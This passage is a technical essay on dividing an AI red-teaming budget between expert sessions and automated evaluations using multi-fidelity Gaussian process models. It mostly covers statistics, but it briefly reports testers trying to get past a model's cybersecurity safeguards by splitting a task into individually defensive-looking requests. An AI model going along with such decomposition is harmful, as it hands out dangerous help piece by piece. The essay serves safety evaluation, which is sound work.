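# Dividing a test budget between expert red-teaming and automated AI evaluations with multi-fidelity Gaussian processes

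## Expert red-teaming and automated tests under one budget

Red-teaming an AI system means trying to make it fail or cause harm so that its developer can find and fix weaknesses. Skilled people can do this by hand, which is slow and fairly expensive, while software can run many tests quickly. A developer preparing a release usually wants both, and has to decide how much of each to pay for and what each should test.

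Engineers who work with simulators face a similar choice between running a detailed simulation a few times and running a rough one thousands of times. One well-developed method fits a single statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the results of both simulators, then uses the model to choose which simulator to run next and on what input. Researchers have tested the parts of this method separately, in engineering and in AI evaluation, but nobody appears to have published a study that uses the whole method to divide effort between human red-teamers and automated tests. The case for doing so is by analogy, so it depends on how closely AI tests resemble simulators.

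### The two kinds of test

An expert session is a bounded period in which a skilled person attacks a system and adapts to its replies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get past Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. This work produced only 11 candidate breaks across four tasks, and Anthropic still had to review the transcripts to interpret them. It found nothing in the 11 that its policy forbids. In one, the model had identified and patched a vulnerability. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that were each defensive or educational on their own. The testers did not get a working end-to-end exploit from Fable 5.1 alone in any task.

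Experts can also give scores. In the same campaign, specialists in biology and chemistry rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 to 4. Two of the chemists rated it equal to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes a similar exercise, in which experts probe a model and answer structured surveys, and distinguishes this from red-teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards. People other than contractors also do this work. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes a Microsoft alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports on a public contest with $300,000 in prizes.

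An automated test is a scripted or AI-generated test scored by a program or by an AI judge, a language model that decides whether a reply counts as a failure. The result is usually a rate with an error bar. For example, Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests across 16 policy areas in seven languages and found that 94.67% of the replies were harmless, give or take 0.73 points. Some automated tests adapt as a person would. In another Anthropic evaluation, a language model plays the human red-teamer and can call the target up to 400 times.

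Researchers disagree about which kind of test has broader coverage. Manual work can find high-value failures but explores only a small, hard-to-reproduce slice of the possible prompts, according to *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) argues that automated attacks have limited creativity and coverage, which makes human input indispensable. Both can be right, because scripts test many inputs of familiar kinds, while people sometimes find a kind that nobody had thought to script.

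### The problem stated formally

Let $x$ describe a test: the type of harm, the style of attack, the language, the tools available to the system. There are two sources of results, expert sessions $H$ and automated tests $L$. Write $f_H(x)$ for the probability that an expert session of kind $x$ produces at least one failure, and $f_L(x)$ for the probability that a single automated attempt does. A session costs $c_H$ and an automated test costs $c_L$, which is much smaller. With a budget $B$, the tester can buy any numbers $n_H$ and $n_L$ such that

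$$n_H c_H + n_L c_L \le B.$$

The quantity of interest is whatever the campaign is meant to estimate. It depends only on $f_H$, so automated results matter only as evidence about what experts would find.

Fidelity is how closely a source of results tracks the quantity one wants to know. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026) reviews engineering versions of this problem, in which the high-fidelity source is the model whose results the engineer trusts. Treating expert sessions as the high-fidelity source here is partly a convention. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any one-time effort to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what real misuse could achieve. The same caution applies to an expert session, because a better expert or another week might have found more.

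The unit also matters a great deal, because an attack success rate can be the share of attempts or the share of sessions that produce a failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such a rate is only an estimate of an underlying probability, which the tester has to define by stating the attack goals, the conditions, the criterion for success and how attempts are combined. They calculate that a prompt with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. Because an expert session includes many attempts, $f_H$ and $f_L$ can differ widely even when the expert and the script exploit the same weakness equally well.

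### Three goals that call for different tests

A campaign might be after an average failure rate,

$$\theta = \sum_x \pi(x)\, f_H(x),$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the weight given to each kind of input, for instance its share of expected use. It might instead want a map of $f_H(x)$ over all $x$, to see where the system is weak and where the failure probability crosses some tolerable level. Or it might want a list of distinct failures with enough detail to fix them. Chouldechova and colleagues call red-teaming of this last sort an "existence proof" and exempt it from their demands on measurement, since one real failure is informative however the tester came across it.

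These goals can require very different divisions of the same budget. Suppose, as a made-up example, that ordinary requests make up 95% of use and fail in 1% of sessions, while requests in a rare language with tools switched on make up the other 5% and fail in 40%. The average failure rate is $0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.40$, or about 3%. Estimating that average as precisely as possible with a fixed number of sessions means allotting them in proportion to $\pi(x)\sqrt{f_H(x)(1-f_H(x))}$, by standard sampling theory, which puts about 79% in ordinary requests. A map that is equally precise for both kinds of request needs sessions in proportion to $f_H(x)(1-f_H(x))$, which puts 96% in the rare language. Someone compiling a list of failures would also start with the rare language, where a session is forty times as likely to reveal one, and would move on once the same failures kept recurring.

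Chaudhuri and Willcox make a corresponding distinction in engineering between estimating a mean and estimating a probability of failure. Reducing the prediction error everywhere can make sense for a mean, but the useful runs for a probability of failure are near the boundary between safe and failed, and accuracy elsewhere mostly doesn't help.

Nobody knows the 1% and the 40% in advance. The tester has to learn them during testing, from only a few expert sessions, and needs a way to predict the likely result of an untried input.

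### What a Gaussian process does

An emulator is a statistical model, fitted to past runs, that predicts the results of new runs. A Gaussian process is a popular emulator because it gives an uncertainty with each prediction. It is a probability distribution over functions. Before any data is collected, a wide range of curves is plausible, and each result rules some of them out.

What ties one input to another is the kernel, a function $k(x, x')$ that says how strongly the results at two inputs should resemble each other. A common kernel is $k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-|x-x'|^2 / 2\ell^2\right)$, where $s^2$ sets how much results vary overall and the length scale $\ell$ sets how far apart two inputs can be and still inform each other. Each observed result is the true value plus observation noise, $y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$, with the noise drawn from a normal distribution of variance $\sigma_n^2$.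 Given $n$ results, and taking the average before any data to be zero, the prediction at a new input $x$ has the mean and variance that Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, set out:

$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}_x^{\top} (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{y}$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_x^{\top} (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{k}_x$$

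Here $\mathbf{y}$ lists the results so far, $\mathbf{k}_x$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and each tested input, $K$ holds the kernel values among the tested inputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of past results, with more weight on nearby tests. The variance is the prior variance minus the part explained by past tests.

Suppose experts score how badly a system behaves in conversations of different lengths, with zero as the typical score, and that sessions of 2, 4 and 12 turns gave −1, −0.5 and +1. Take a length scale of two turns, an overall variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. At 3 turns, between two tests that roughly agree, the formulas give a prediction of −0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.30. At 8 turns they give 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.98, barely below the value of 1 they would give with no data, because every test is at least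 two length scales away. At 2 turns, where the measured score was −1, the prediction is −0.91 because the formulas treat part of that score as noise and move the estimate towards zero.

The results $\mathbf{y}$ do not appear in the formula for the variance. So long as the kernel stays fixed, one can calculate how much a test at 8 turns would shrink the uncertainty before paying for it. This is what makes the Gaussian process handy for active learning, which means choosing each new test in the light of the results so far. (In practice people estimate the length scale from the same data, so the calculation is only as good as that estimate. Results of the form "failed" or "did not fail" also need a different noise model, since they are nothing like normally distributed.)

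More testing reduces uncertainty about a system's failure rate, but not the chance variation between attempts. Suppose a system fails in 30% of attempts at some input. The standard error on that figure is about 14 points after 10 attempts and about 1.4 after 1,000. But however many tests are run, the next attempt will still fail with probability 0.3. The noise term represents this chance variation. A sensible rule for choosing tests aims to reduce the uncertainty about $f_H$, not the noise. The chemists' scores of 3, 3 and 0 for the same model suggest that the noise among experts can be large. If it is, one session changes the estimate only a little, and the tester has to choose between repeating it and testing a new input.

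### What a formal rule would replace

Developers already use judgment to combine the two kinds of test. OpenAI runs a suite of automated "Scalable Evaluations" on every model its framework covers, each with a threshold fixed in advance. An internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and may ask for "Deep Dives", which can include expert red-teaming. If the automated scores stay below their thresholds, the group may recommend nothing further. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach. Similarly, Anthropic says it may skip high-effort investigations for some models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change the risk assessment.

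That last argument is an informal value-of-information calculation. A formal rule would estimate how much each candidate test, expert or automated, at each $x$, would reduce the uncertainty about the quantity of interest, divide that by the test's cost, and run the test with the highest score. In practice, this rule would probably differ most from a threshold where automated tests find nothing. A threshold gives no reason to send an expert there, but if a Gaussian process has no expert results near that $x$, its prediction of what an expert would find remains uncertain, so the rule may rank a session there quite highly. People would still have to choose the inputs, the goal and the definition of a failure, and if they chose the goal badly, the rule would optimise the wrong thing more efficiently.

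### Prediction, cost and a system that changes

Does the cheap result predict the expensive one? For an average rate, Chaudhuri and Willcox give a formula that shows how much hangs on this. It comes from a simpler method than a Gaussian process, one that uses many cheap results to correct a small expensive sample. With two sources whose results have correlation $\rho$, the best split of a budget multiplies the mean squared error of an all-expensive campaign by

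$$\left[\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \sqrt{\tfrac{c_L}{c_H}\,\rho^2}\,\right]^2.$$

If an automated test costs a thousandth as much as an expert session, and their results have a correlation of 0.9, using both cuts the error to about 22% of what expert sessions alone would give on the same budget. At a correlation of 0.5, the error only falls to 78%, and even free automated tests could not bring it below 75%. A constant bias in the automated tests doesn't increase the error, provided their results rise and fall with the experts' results.

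The correlation may be weak. A test on which every model scores near the ceiling cannot predict anything, and the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* complains that models keep saturating the formal tests, so Anthropic leans on red-teaming and similar exercises. Anthropic called its automated test of online influence campaigns inconclusive because, although the model scored near the top, the users were simulated and real people may respond differently. The cheap source's error also hardly ever has a known limit in practice, according to Mikkola and colleagues. They give a human expert as one example, though in their setting the human is the cheap source, whereas here the automated test is.

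The standard set-up assumes that each source has a known cost that is the same at every input. Capping an automated attack at 400 calls puts an upper limit on its cost. Nobody can say beforehand how long an expert will need to break a given safeguard, but a contract for a fixed number of hours fixes the cost of the session. However, $f_H(x)$ then means the probability of failure within that many hours, so sessions of different lengths no longer measure the same thing.

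The tested system may also change between tests. A simulator gives comparable results months apart, but frontier models change even during a single campaign, and Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) hold in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that red-teaming has to be repeated whenever the target's structure is revised. In Anthropic's human-run biology and chemistry exercises, participants mostly worked with an earlier snapshot without harmlessness safeguards, which the company considered representative, while some of the automated biology tests ran on the final version. If such results are pooled, a gap between expert and automated scores could come from the tests or from the models. Even the text placed around a model can matter more than the choice of test. When Anthropic ran its harmful-request evaluation on Fable 5.1 with the system prompt from its consumer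 product (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), the share of harmful replies dropped from 5.3% to 0.5%.

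## A statistical model linking cheap and expensive results

To use both kinds of test, a tester needs a model that predicts what experts would find from expert and automated results together. The usual starting point is a paper on simulators. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, combined a few runs of a complex simulator with many runs of a simpler one, and tried this on two versions of an oil reservoir model. They linked the two levels by the equation

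$$f_H(x) = \rho\, f_L(x) + \delta(x).$$

Here $\rho$ is a slope that scales the cheap result and, unlike the correlation written with the same letter earlier, can exceed 1. The discrepancy $\delta$ is the part of the expensive result that the cheap result cannot predict. The functions $f_L$ and $\delta$ have independent Gaussian process priors, with kernels $k_L$ and $k_\delta$. For now, $f_H$ and $f_L$ are average scores, such as severity ratings from experts and from an AI judge, because probabilities need an extra step.

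The model is still widely used. *Bayesian Emulation of Multi-fidelity Earth System Modelling Using Hierarchical Gaussian Processes* (2026) compares Bayesian versions of multi-fidelity emulation on a tsunami simulator and a land-surface model. It also cites work on atmospheric radiation in which adding low-fidelity runs roughly halved the prediction error.

The equation assumes that once we know the cheap result at $x$, cheap results at other inputs give no further information about the expensive result at $x$ (Le Gratiet, 2018, *Recursive co-kriging model for Design of Computer experiments*). This is reasonable for two versions of one simulator but more doubtful for red-teaming. An expert who starts in one language may switch to another when attacks in the first fail, and the outcome then also depends on how weak the system is in the second language. Defining each kind of session broadly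 enough to include the usual switches would help.

### The covariance, block by block

A Gaussian process needs a covariance for every pair of results. With two sources there are three sorts of pair, and each covariance follows from substituting the equation and using the independence of $f_L$ and $\delta$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}[f_L(x), f_L(x')] = k_L(x,x')$$

$$\mathrm{Cov}[f_L(x), f_H(x')] = \mathrm{Cov}[f_L(x),\, \rho f_L(x') + \delta(x')] = \rho\, k_L(x,x')$$

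$$\mathrm{Cov}[f_H(x), f_H(x')] = \rho^2 k_L(x,x') + k_\delta(x,x')$$

The covariance between two automated results is $k_L$. Between an automated result and an expert result it is $\rho k_L$, because they share only the automated part of the model. If $\rho$ is zero, this covariance is zero and the automated tests don't help predict expert results. Two expert results share both the scaled automated part and the discrepancy, so an unexpected result in one expert session also shifts the prediction for similar sessions, even where the automated tests showed no difference.

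Let the matrices $C_{LL}$, $C_{LH}$ and $C_{HH}$ hold these three covariances, in the order given, for every pair of tested inputs. With a noise variance of $\sigma_L^2$ for automated tests and $\sigma_H^2$ for expert sessions, the full matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} C_{LL}+\sigma_L^2 I & C_{LH} \\ C_{LH}^{\top} & C_{HH}+\sigma_H^2 I \end{pmatrix}.$$

The prediction formulas are the same as for a single source, except that this matrix replaces $K + \sigma_n^2 I$ and $\mathbf{y}$ lists the automated results followed by the expert ones.

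### Why more cheap tests eventually stop helping

Suppose a tester runs enough automated tests to remove all uncertainty about $f_L$. Then $\rho f_L(x)$ is a fixed number, and any remaining uncertainty about $f_H(x)$ comes from $\delta(x)$. Automated results don't depend on $\delta$, so only expert sessions can reduce its variance.

The earlier example had experts scoring conversations of 2, 4 and 12 turns, and the prediction at 8 turns had a standard deviation of 0.98. Let the overall variance of 1 now consist of 0.64 that automated tests can predict ($\rho = 0.8$, with a variance of 1 for $f_L$) and 0.36 that they cannot. Unlimited automated tests at every length would bring the standard deviation at 8 turns down to 0.59, and there it would stay. But if the discrepancy changes more slowly with length, with a length scale of six turns instead of two, the same three sessions and the same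 automated tests give 0.29. (The three sessions alone would then give 0.88.)

The smoothness of the discrepancy between expert and automated results matters about as much as its size. When the discrepancy is smooth, a few expert sessions can measure it over a wide range of inputs, and the automated tests fill in the detail. Sahli Costabal, Perdikaris and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-fidelity classification using Gaussian processes*, found this pattern in simulations of heart tissue, where the discrepancy tended to vary over longer distances than the low-fidelity result did. The pattern may well not hold in red-teaming, because experts contribute new kinds of attack, and a new attack might work on a narrow set of inputs but not on similar ones.

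### Fitting one level at a time

Fitting everything at once means inverting a matrix whose size is the total number of results. Le Gratiet showed, in a method published with Josselin Garnier, that one can fit the levels in turn. Fit a Gaussian process to the cheap results alone. Then take the inputs that have both kinds of result, compute the differences $y_H - \rho\, y_L$, and fit a second Gaussian process to those. The prediction for the expensive source has mean and variance

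$$\mu_H(x) = \rho\,\mu_L(x) + \mu_\delta(x), \qquad \sigma_H^2(x) = \rho^2\sigma_L^2(x) + \sigma_\delta^2(x).$$

Le Gratiet proved that these equal the predictions from the full matrix, provided every expensive input also has a cheap result.

The computation saved by working level by level depends on the number of levels. The computation needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its size, so with five levels of 1,000 results each, working level by level takes about a twenty-fifth of the computation. With 1,000 automated results and 30 expert sessions, it saves only about 8%, since the automated results make up nearly all of the matrix. A red-teaming campaign would mostly benefit from having the variance in two separate parts. More automated tests at an input will help if $\rho^2\sigma_L^2$ is the larger part there, but mostly won't if $\sigma_\delta^2$ is larger.

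The proof also assumes simulators that return the same output every time. Automated tests of a language model do not, so each difference $y_H - \rho\,y_L$ contains noise from both the expert and automated results, and the two-step fit is an approximation. The approximation is good if the tester repeats the automated test many times at each shared input and uses the average. Averaging also keeps the matrix small, because a thousand attempts of the same kind then count as one result with little noise.

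A Gaussian process may be unsuitable for the cheap data if there is still a very large amount of it. In *Multifidelity-Augmented Gaussian Process Inputs for Surrogate Modeling from Scarce Data*, Rex, Qian and Peterson (2026) let any kind of model fit the cheap results, then use its predictions as extra inputs to the Gaussian process for the expensive results.

### Links that are not straight lines

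Using a single $\rho$ assumes that a one-point rise in the automated score corresponds to the same rise in the expert score at every $x$. The mildest way to relax this assumption is to let $\rho$ vary with $x$, which Le Gratiet found worthwhile on a hydrodynamic simulator. A tester might use a separate $\rho$ for each type of harm.

Heo and Sung (2023), in *Active Learning for a Recursive Non-Additive Emulator for Multi-Fidelity Computer Experiments*, go further and replace the straight line with an unknown function,

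$$f_H(x) = W\big(x,\, f_L(x)\big),$$

where $W$ is itself a Gaussian process whose inputs are $x$ and the cheap result. The linear model is the special case $W = \rho f_L + \delta$. In one of their examples the cheap simulator follows a sine wave and the expensive one is proportional to its square, so cheap results of $-1$ and $+1$ lead to the same expensive result at a given slope, and no constant $\rho$ can represent that. Given 13 cheap runs and 8 expensive ones, the linear model predicted badly, while theirs followed the true curve with narrow error bands. They also derived formulas for the mean and variance, which earlier nonlinear versions had to approximate by random sampling.

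The relationship between automated scores and red-teaming results is probably curved. A session contains many attempts, so the share of sessions with a failure levels off near 100% while the rate per attempt is still fairly low. But $W$ has to learn the curve's shape from expensive results, which takes sessions spread over the whole range of automated scores. The method also depends on enough cheap data. In the same sine-wave example with only 8 cheap runs, none of them in the middle of the range, the cheap emulator was wrong there and the prediction for the expensive simulator fell back to roughly its overall average.

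Another extension suits a source with adjustable accuracy. *Active Learning with Adaptive Non-Stationary Kernel for Continuous-Fidelity Surrogate Models* (Boutelet and Sung, 2025) studies simulators that divide space into a mesh of size $t$. It models the output as $y(x,t) = \varphi(x) + \delta(x,t)$, where $\varphi$ is the exact solution and the error $\delta$ goes to zero as $t$ does. The model can then predict the exact solution, even though no simulator run reaches it.

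An automated attack has similar settings, such as the number of calls it may make. The mesh model's rate of convergence comes from numerical analysis, which bounds the error by a multiple of $t^2$ under some conditions. There is no such result showing that an automated attacker with unlimited calls ends up behaving like an expert, so it would be a mistake to rely on treating an expert as the limit of an ever longer automated attack. It seems safer to use the continuous setting only to relate automated attacks of different lengths, and to keep a separate discrepancy between the longest of them and the experts.

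A developer may also have several cheap sources with no natural order. A fixed list of prompts, an AI attacker and a crowd of non-experts probably each differ from experts in their own way. Ji, Mak and colleagues (2022), in *A graphical multi-fidelity Gaussian process model*, arrange such sources in a graph with arrows from each source to its refinements, and model each refinement $t$ as a weighted sum of its immediate predecessors plus a discrepancy:

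$$f_t(x) = \sum_{s\,\to\,t} \rho_s(x)\, f_s(x) + \delta_t(x).$$

The graph model was tested on five artificial simulators that do not form a single chain. The ordinary model, restricted to the longest chain of three, did only slightly better than expensive runs alone, while the graph model did much better. Some of that gain must come from extra data, since the graph model also used 125 runs of the two simulators outside the chain. The drawback for red-teaming is that each source pointing directly to the expert results in the graph adds another $\rho$ to estimate from the same few expert sessions.

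### Yes-or-no outcomes

Most red-teaming results are not scores. An attempt or a session either produces a failure or doesn't. A Gaussian process fitted directly to zeros and ones can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1, and its constant noise is wrong too, because the chance variation $p(1-p)$ shrinks as $p$ approaches either end. (Some AI-evaluation research uses normal noise for such data all the same, and a later section takes up the case for it.)

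The standard remedy is to apply the linear model to hidden quantities that have no upper or lower limit, and then convert them to probabilities. With $f_L$ and $f_H$ once more the probabilities of failure per attempt and per session,

$$f_L(x) = \Phi\big(g_L(x)\big), \qquad f_H(x) = \Phi\big(g_H(x)\big), \qquad g_H(x) = \rho\, g_L(x) + \delta(x).$$

The function $\Phi$, called the probit link, is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It turns $-2$ into 2.3%, $-1$ into 16% and 0 into 50%. Sahli Costabal and colleagues built one of the first two-level classifiers of this type, using the logistic function, a similar S-shaped curve, in place of $\Phi$. *Multi-fidelity Batch Active Learning for Gaussian Process Classifiers* (Cutforth, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the probit version to map the probability that a laser ignites a rocket combustor. At some inputs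 turbulence makes the outcome random, so the same test can succeed once and fail the next time, as can happen in red-teaming.

The hidden scale also accounts for some of the difference between failure rates per attempt and per session. With $\rho = 0.8$ and $\delta = 1.6$, a failure rate of 2.3% per automated attempt corresponds to failure in 50% of expert sessions, and a rate of 16% corresponds to 79%.

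The predicted chance of failure in a new session is the average of $\Phi(g_H)$ over the remaining uncertainty in $g_H$. If $g_H$ has a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, this average is $\Phi\big(\mu/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}\big)$. With a mean of $-2$ and no uncertainty, the predicted chance of failure is 2.3%. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 1.5, it is 13%, because values of $g_H$ above the mean raise the average more than values below the mean reduce it. An input that no expert has tried can therefore have a fairly high predicted failure rate even if the best guess for $g_H$ is low.

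This extra step makes predictions harder to calculate. When the noise is normal, multiplying a Gaussian prior by the likelihood gives another Gaussian, which we can calculate exactly with matrix algebra. A yes-or-no result instead multiplies the prior by $\Phi(g)$ for a failure or $1-\Phi(g)$ for a success. A failure shrinks the prior at low values of $g$ and barely changes it at high values, so the resulting distribution is lopsided. After $n$ results, the distribution is a product of $n$ such factors and a Gaussian in many dimensions, and the integrals needed for a prediction have no closed form. With scores, we could also calculate in advance how much a test would reduce the variance, but here the reduction depends on whether the test finds a failure.

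Sahli Costabal and colleagues handle this by random sampling from the exact distribution, which took about ten minutes on a laptop for 95 results and up to two hours for 639. Cutforth and colleagues have to refit the model many times as new data arrive, so they use variational inference, which replaces the sampling with an optimisation. They choose a limited set of inputs, called inducing points, and assume that the values of $g_L$ and $\delta$ there have Gaussian distributions $q(u_L)$ and $q(u_\delta)$ with unknown means and covariances. Then they adjust those means and covariances, along with $\rho$ and the kernel parameters, to maximise

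$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(\mathbf{y}_L \mid g_L)] + \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(\mathbf{y}_H \mid g_H)] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(u_L)\,\|\,p(u_L)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(u_\delta)\,\|\,p(u_\delta)\big].$$

The first two terms are higher for distributions under which the observed failures and successes were likely. The other two, Kullback–Leibler divergences, penalise moving further from the prior than the data justify. For fixed parameters, the maximum is the member of the chosen family closest to the exact distribution, as measured by the same divergence.

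Cutforth and colleagues' approximation treats $g_L$ and $\delta$ as independent, although they are linked in the exact distribution. When an expert finds a failure, the reason could be a high $g_L$ or a high $\delta$, so if one turns out lower, the other must be higher. A tester who plans to spend money according to the variances should probably check some of them against the slower sampling method.

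In the heart-tissue study, adding cheap results made a classifier much better at finding a rare abnormal rhythm. The expensive simulation was a two-dimensional patch, the cheap one was a one-dimensional cable, and only 13% of the inputs in the test set produced the abnormal rhythm. A classifier trained on 10 expensive runs alone found 3% of the abnormal cases, and adding 84 cheap runs raised that to 83%. With 50 expensive runs, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 74.1% without the cheap runs and 99.6% with them. Sahli Costabal and colleagues attribute the advantage to the rarity of the abnormal rhythm, because the cheap runs already outline the small region where it occurs. This is encouraging for AI testing, since serious failures of AI systems are also rare. But the simulations had no noise, so a single run settled the outcome at its input, which a single expert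 session does not do.

A test with human judgments had mixed results. Klyuchnikov and Burnaev (2018), in *Gaussian Process Classification for Variable Fidelity Data*, used a single annotator's label as the cheap source and the majority vote of several annotators as the expensive one. They trained on 75 expensive labels and three times as many cheap ones, and measured how well each classifier ranked the cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On music genres, the two-level model scored 0.851, against 0.772 for a Gaussian process trained only on expensive labels. However, a Gaussian process that treated all the labels as coming from one source scored 0.849. On the sentiment of short texts, the two-level model scored 0.504, no better than chance. Klyuchnikov and Burnaev attribute this to the kernel, the function that measures how alike two texts are, which did not suit the data.

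### Noise that differs between sources

With yes-or-no results, the probability of a yes determines the noise variance. With graded scores, the tester has to estimate the variance, which probably differs between the two sources. *Sequential design of multi-fidelity computer experiments* (Stroh, Bect and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to do this. The more flexible one models the logarithm of the noise variance with its own Gaussian process, which lets the variance change from input to input and keeps it positive. The simpler one, used in the paper's experiments, estimates a single variance for each level of fidelity.

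The flexible version needs a lot of data. In *Multilevel Emulation for Stochastic Computer Models*, Kennedy, Henderson and Wilson (2020; a different Kennedy) fitted such a model to 50 runs of an artificial simulator whose average output was a wave. The model predicted an almost straight line and treated the wave as noise. They also studied a wind-farm simulator in which one accurate run takes as much computation as 60 rough ones. There they assumed constant noise for the rough runs, let the noise vary for the accurate runs, and relied on the rough runs to establish the shape of the average.

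A few dozen expert sessions are too few to estimate how the noise among experts varies across inputs. They are enough to estimate about one variance for experts and one for automated tests, and the expert variance still requires some repeated sessions in which different experts work on the same kind of input. An average and a variance may not be enough to predict how bad the worst sessions get. *MF-GLaM* (2025) links all the parameters of a flexible distribution across fidelity levels, so cheap runs help predict the whole distribution of expensive results, including any skew.

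### Why every campaign needs a paired pilot

Automated results alone provide no information about $\rho$ or $\delta$. Their likelihood depends only on $k_L$ and $\sigma_L^2$, so even a million of them would leave the link to expert results as uncertain as before. Stroh and colleagues point out more generally that each level needs enough runs to estimate its own parameters, however expensive that level is. Klyuchnikov and Burnaev cite a related impossibility result for crowdsourced labels, which shows that without some trustworthy labels, in some cases no method can work out how reliable the annotators are.

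Expert results alone are not enough either unless they cover a range of automated scores. Suppose the AI judge gives an average score of 1 at every input in the pilot and the experts give 2. Then $\rho = 2$ with no discrepancy, $\rho = 1$ with a discrepancy of 1, and $\rho = 0$ with a discrepancy of 2 all fit equally well. At a new input where the judge gives 2, these three fits predict expert scores of 4, 3 and 2. So the pilot has to include inputs with low automated scores as well as high ones, which means paying experts to test some inputs where the automated tests found nothing.

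Even with a good range, $\delta$ is flexible enough to reproduce part of $\rho f_L$, and the prior on $\delta$ affects how much is attributed to each term. A similar problem is well known in a later model by Kennedy and O'Hagan, which adjusts a simulator's unknown settings to match real measurements. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), the discrepancy and the settings in that model are "fundamentally confounded" without assumptions about the error, and the prior's influence can persist however much data one collects. Many researchers still regard the model as a gold standard for predicting between observed points. Similarly, a poor estimate of $\rho$ probably does little harm to predictions close to past expert sessions and much more harm to predictions far from them.

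Pairing means running the automated test at the same inputs as the expert sessions. The difference $y_H - \rho\,y_L$ then measures the discrepancy directly, as in *Multifidelity Data Fusion via Gradient-Enhanced Gaussian Process Regression* (2020), with no need to estimate the automated result from those at nearby inputs. Pairing isn't strictly necessary. In an example in *Multifidelity Computer Model Emulation with High-Dimensional Output* (2019), 2 of 10 high-fidelity inputs had no low-fidelity partner, and the combined model still clearly beat one fitted to the high-fidelity runs alone. But automated tests cost so little that there is hardly ever a reason to leave a session unpaired.

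How large should the pilot be? As a rough guide, if the discrepancies at different pilot inputs are independent, the standard error of $\rho$ after $n$ pairs is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\delta) + \sigma_H^2}}{s_L\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s_L$ is the standard deviation of the automated results across the pilot. With the earlier values ($\mathrm{Var}(\delta) = 0.36$, $\sigma_H^2 = 0.1$, $s_L = 1$), ten pairs give $\rho = 0.8$ with a standard error of about 0.21, and thirty pairs bring it to 0.12. Yes-or-no outcomes are much less informative. On the probit scale, one session with a 50% chance of failure tells us about as much as a score with a noise variance of 1.6, and one with a 5% chance about as much as a score with a variance of 4.5. Thirty pairs then leave standard errors of roughly 0.25 and 0.40. Asking experts to grade how far each attack got, as well as whether it succeeded, could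 save a good many sessions, if different experts use the grades in much the same way.

Predictions should account for the remaining uncertainty in $\rho$. *Objective Bayesian Analysis of a Cokriging Model for Hierarchical Multifidelity Codes* (2019) lists the estimation of this scale factor among the sources of extra predictive variance, and Le Gratiet gives formulas that include it. Software that treats the best estimate as exact will produce overconfident predictions after a small pilot. If the pilot estimate of $\rho$ is close to zero, the term $\rho f_L$ becomes negligible and the model reduces to an ordinary Gaussian process on the expert sessions, so the rest of the budget should go to experts.

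## Choosing the next test and its fidelity together

After the paired pilot, the tester has a fitted model and most of the budget left, and must choose an input and a source for the next test. These choices depend on each other, because an expert session that is worth its price in one language can waste money in another where automated tests already predict its result well. Stroh and colleagues therefore make both choices with one score. Their rule, maximal rate of stepwise uncertainty reduction, selects the test with the largest expected fall in uncertainty per unit of cost. They trace the idea, which predates multi-fidelity simulation, to a 1960 procedure for finding the faulty component in electronic equipment.

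### Uncertainty removed per unit of cost

Let $U_n$ be the uncertainty about the quantity of interest after $n$ tests. Let $s$ be the source, either automated tests $L$ or experts $H$, and let $c_s$ be its cost. The next test is then

$$(x_{n+1},\, s_{n+1}) = \arg\max_{x,\,s}\ \frac{U_n - \mathbb{E}_n\big[U_{n+1} \mid x, s\big]}{c_s}.$$

The tester doesn't know a test's result before running it, so the expectation $\mathbb{E}_n$ averages over the possible results, weighting each by its probability under the model fitted so far. For a yes-or-no test, the tester works out how much uncertainty would remain after a failure and after no failure, and weights the two by the predicted chance of each.

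The tester picks $U_n$ to suit the goal. It can be the variance of $\theta$ if the goal is to estimate an average failure rate $\theta$, or the variance of $f_H(x)$ averaged over all inputs if the goal is a map. Chaudhuri and Willcox present this ratio as the ideal criterion for any measure of risk or reliability, though some methods they review choose the input first and then the fidelity. The cost can also vary with the input. In *Inverse Design of Cellular Composites for Targeted Nonlinear Mechanical Response* (2026), a simulation's running time depended on the design as well as the resolution, so a separate Gaussian process predicted it.

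When the noise is normal and the model's parameters are fixed, the expected fall has a simple form. Let $T$ be a quantity such as $\theta$ or the value of $f_H$ at some input, and let the subscript $n$ mark variances and covariances given the results so far. One test of input $x$ with source $s$ reduces the variance of $T$ by

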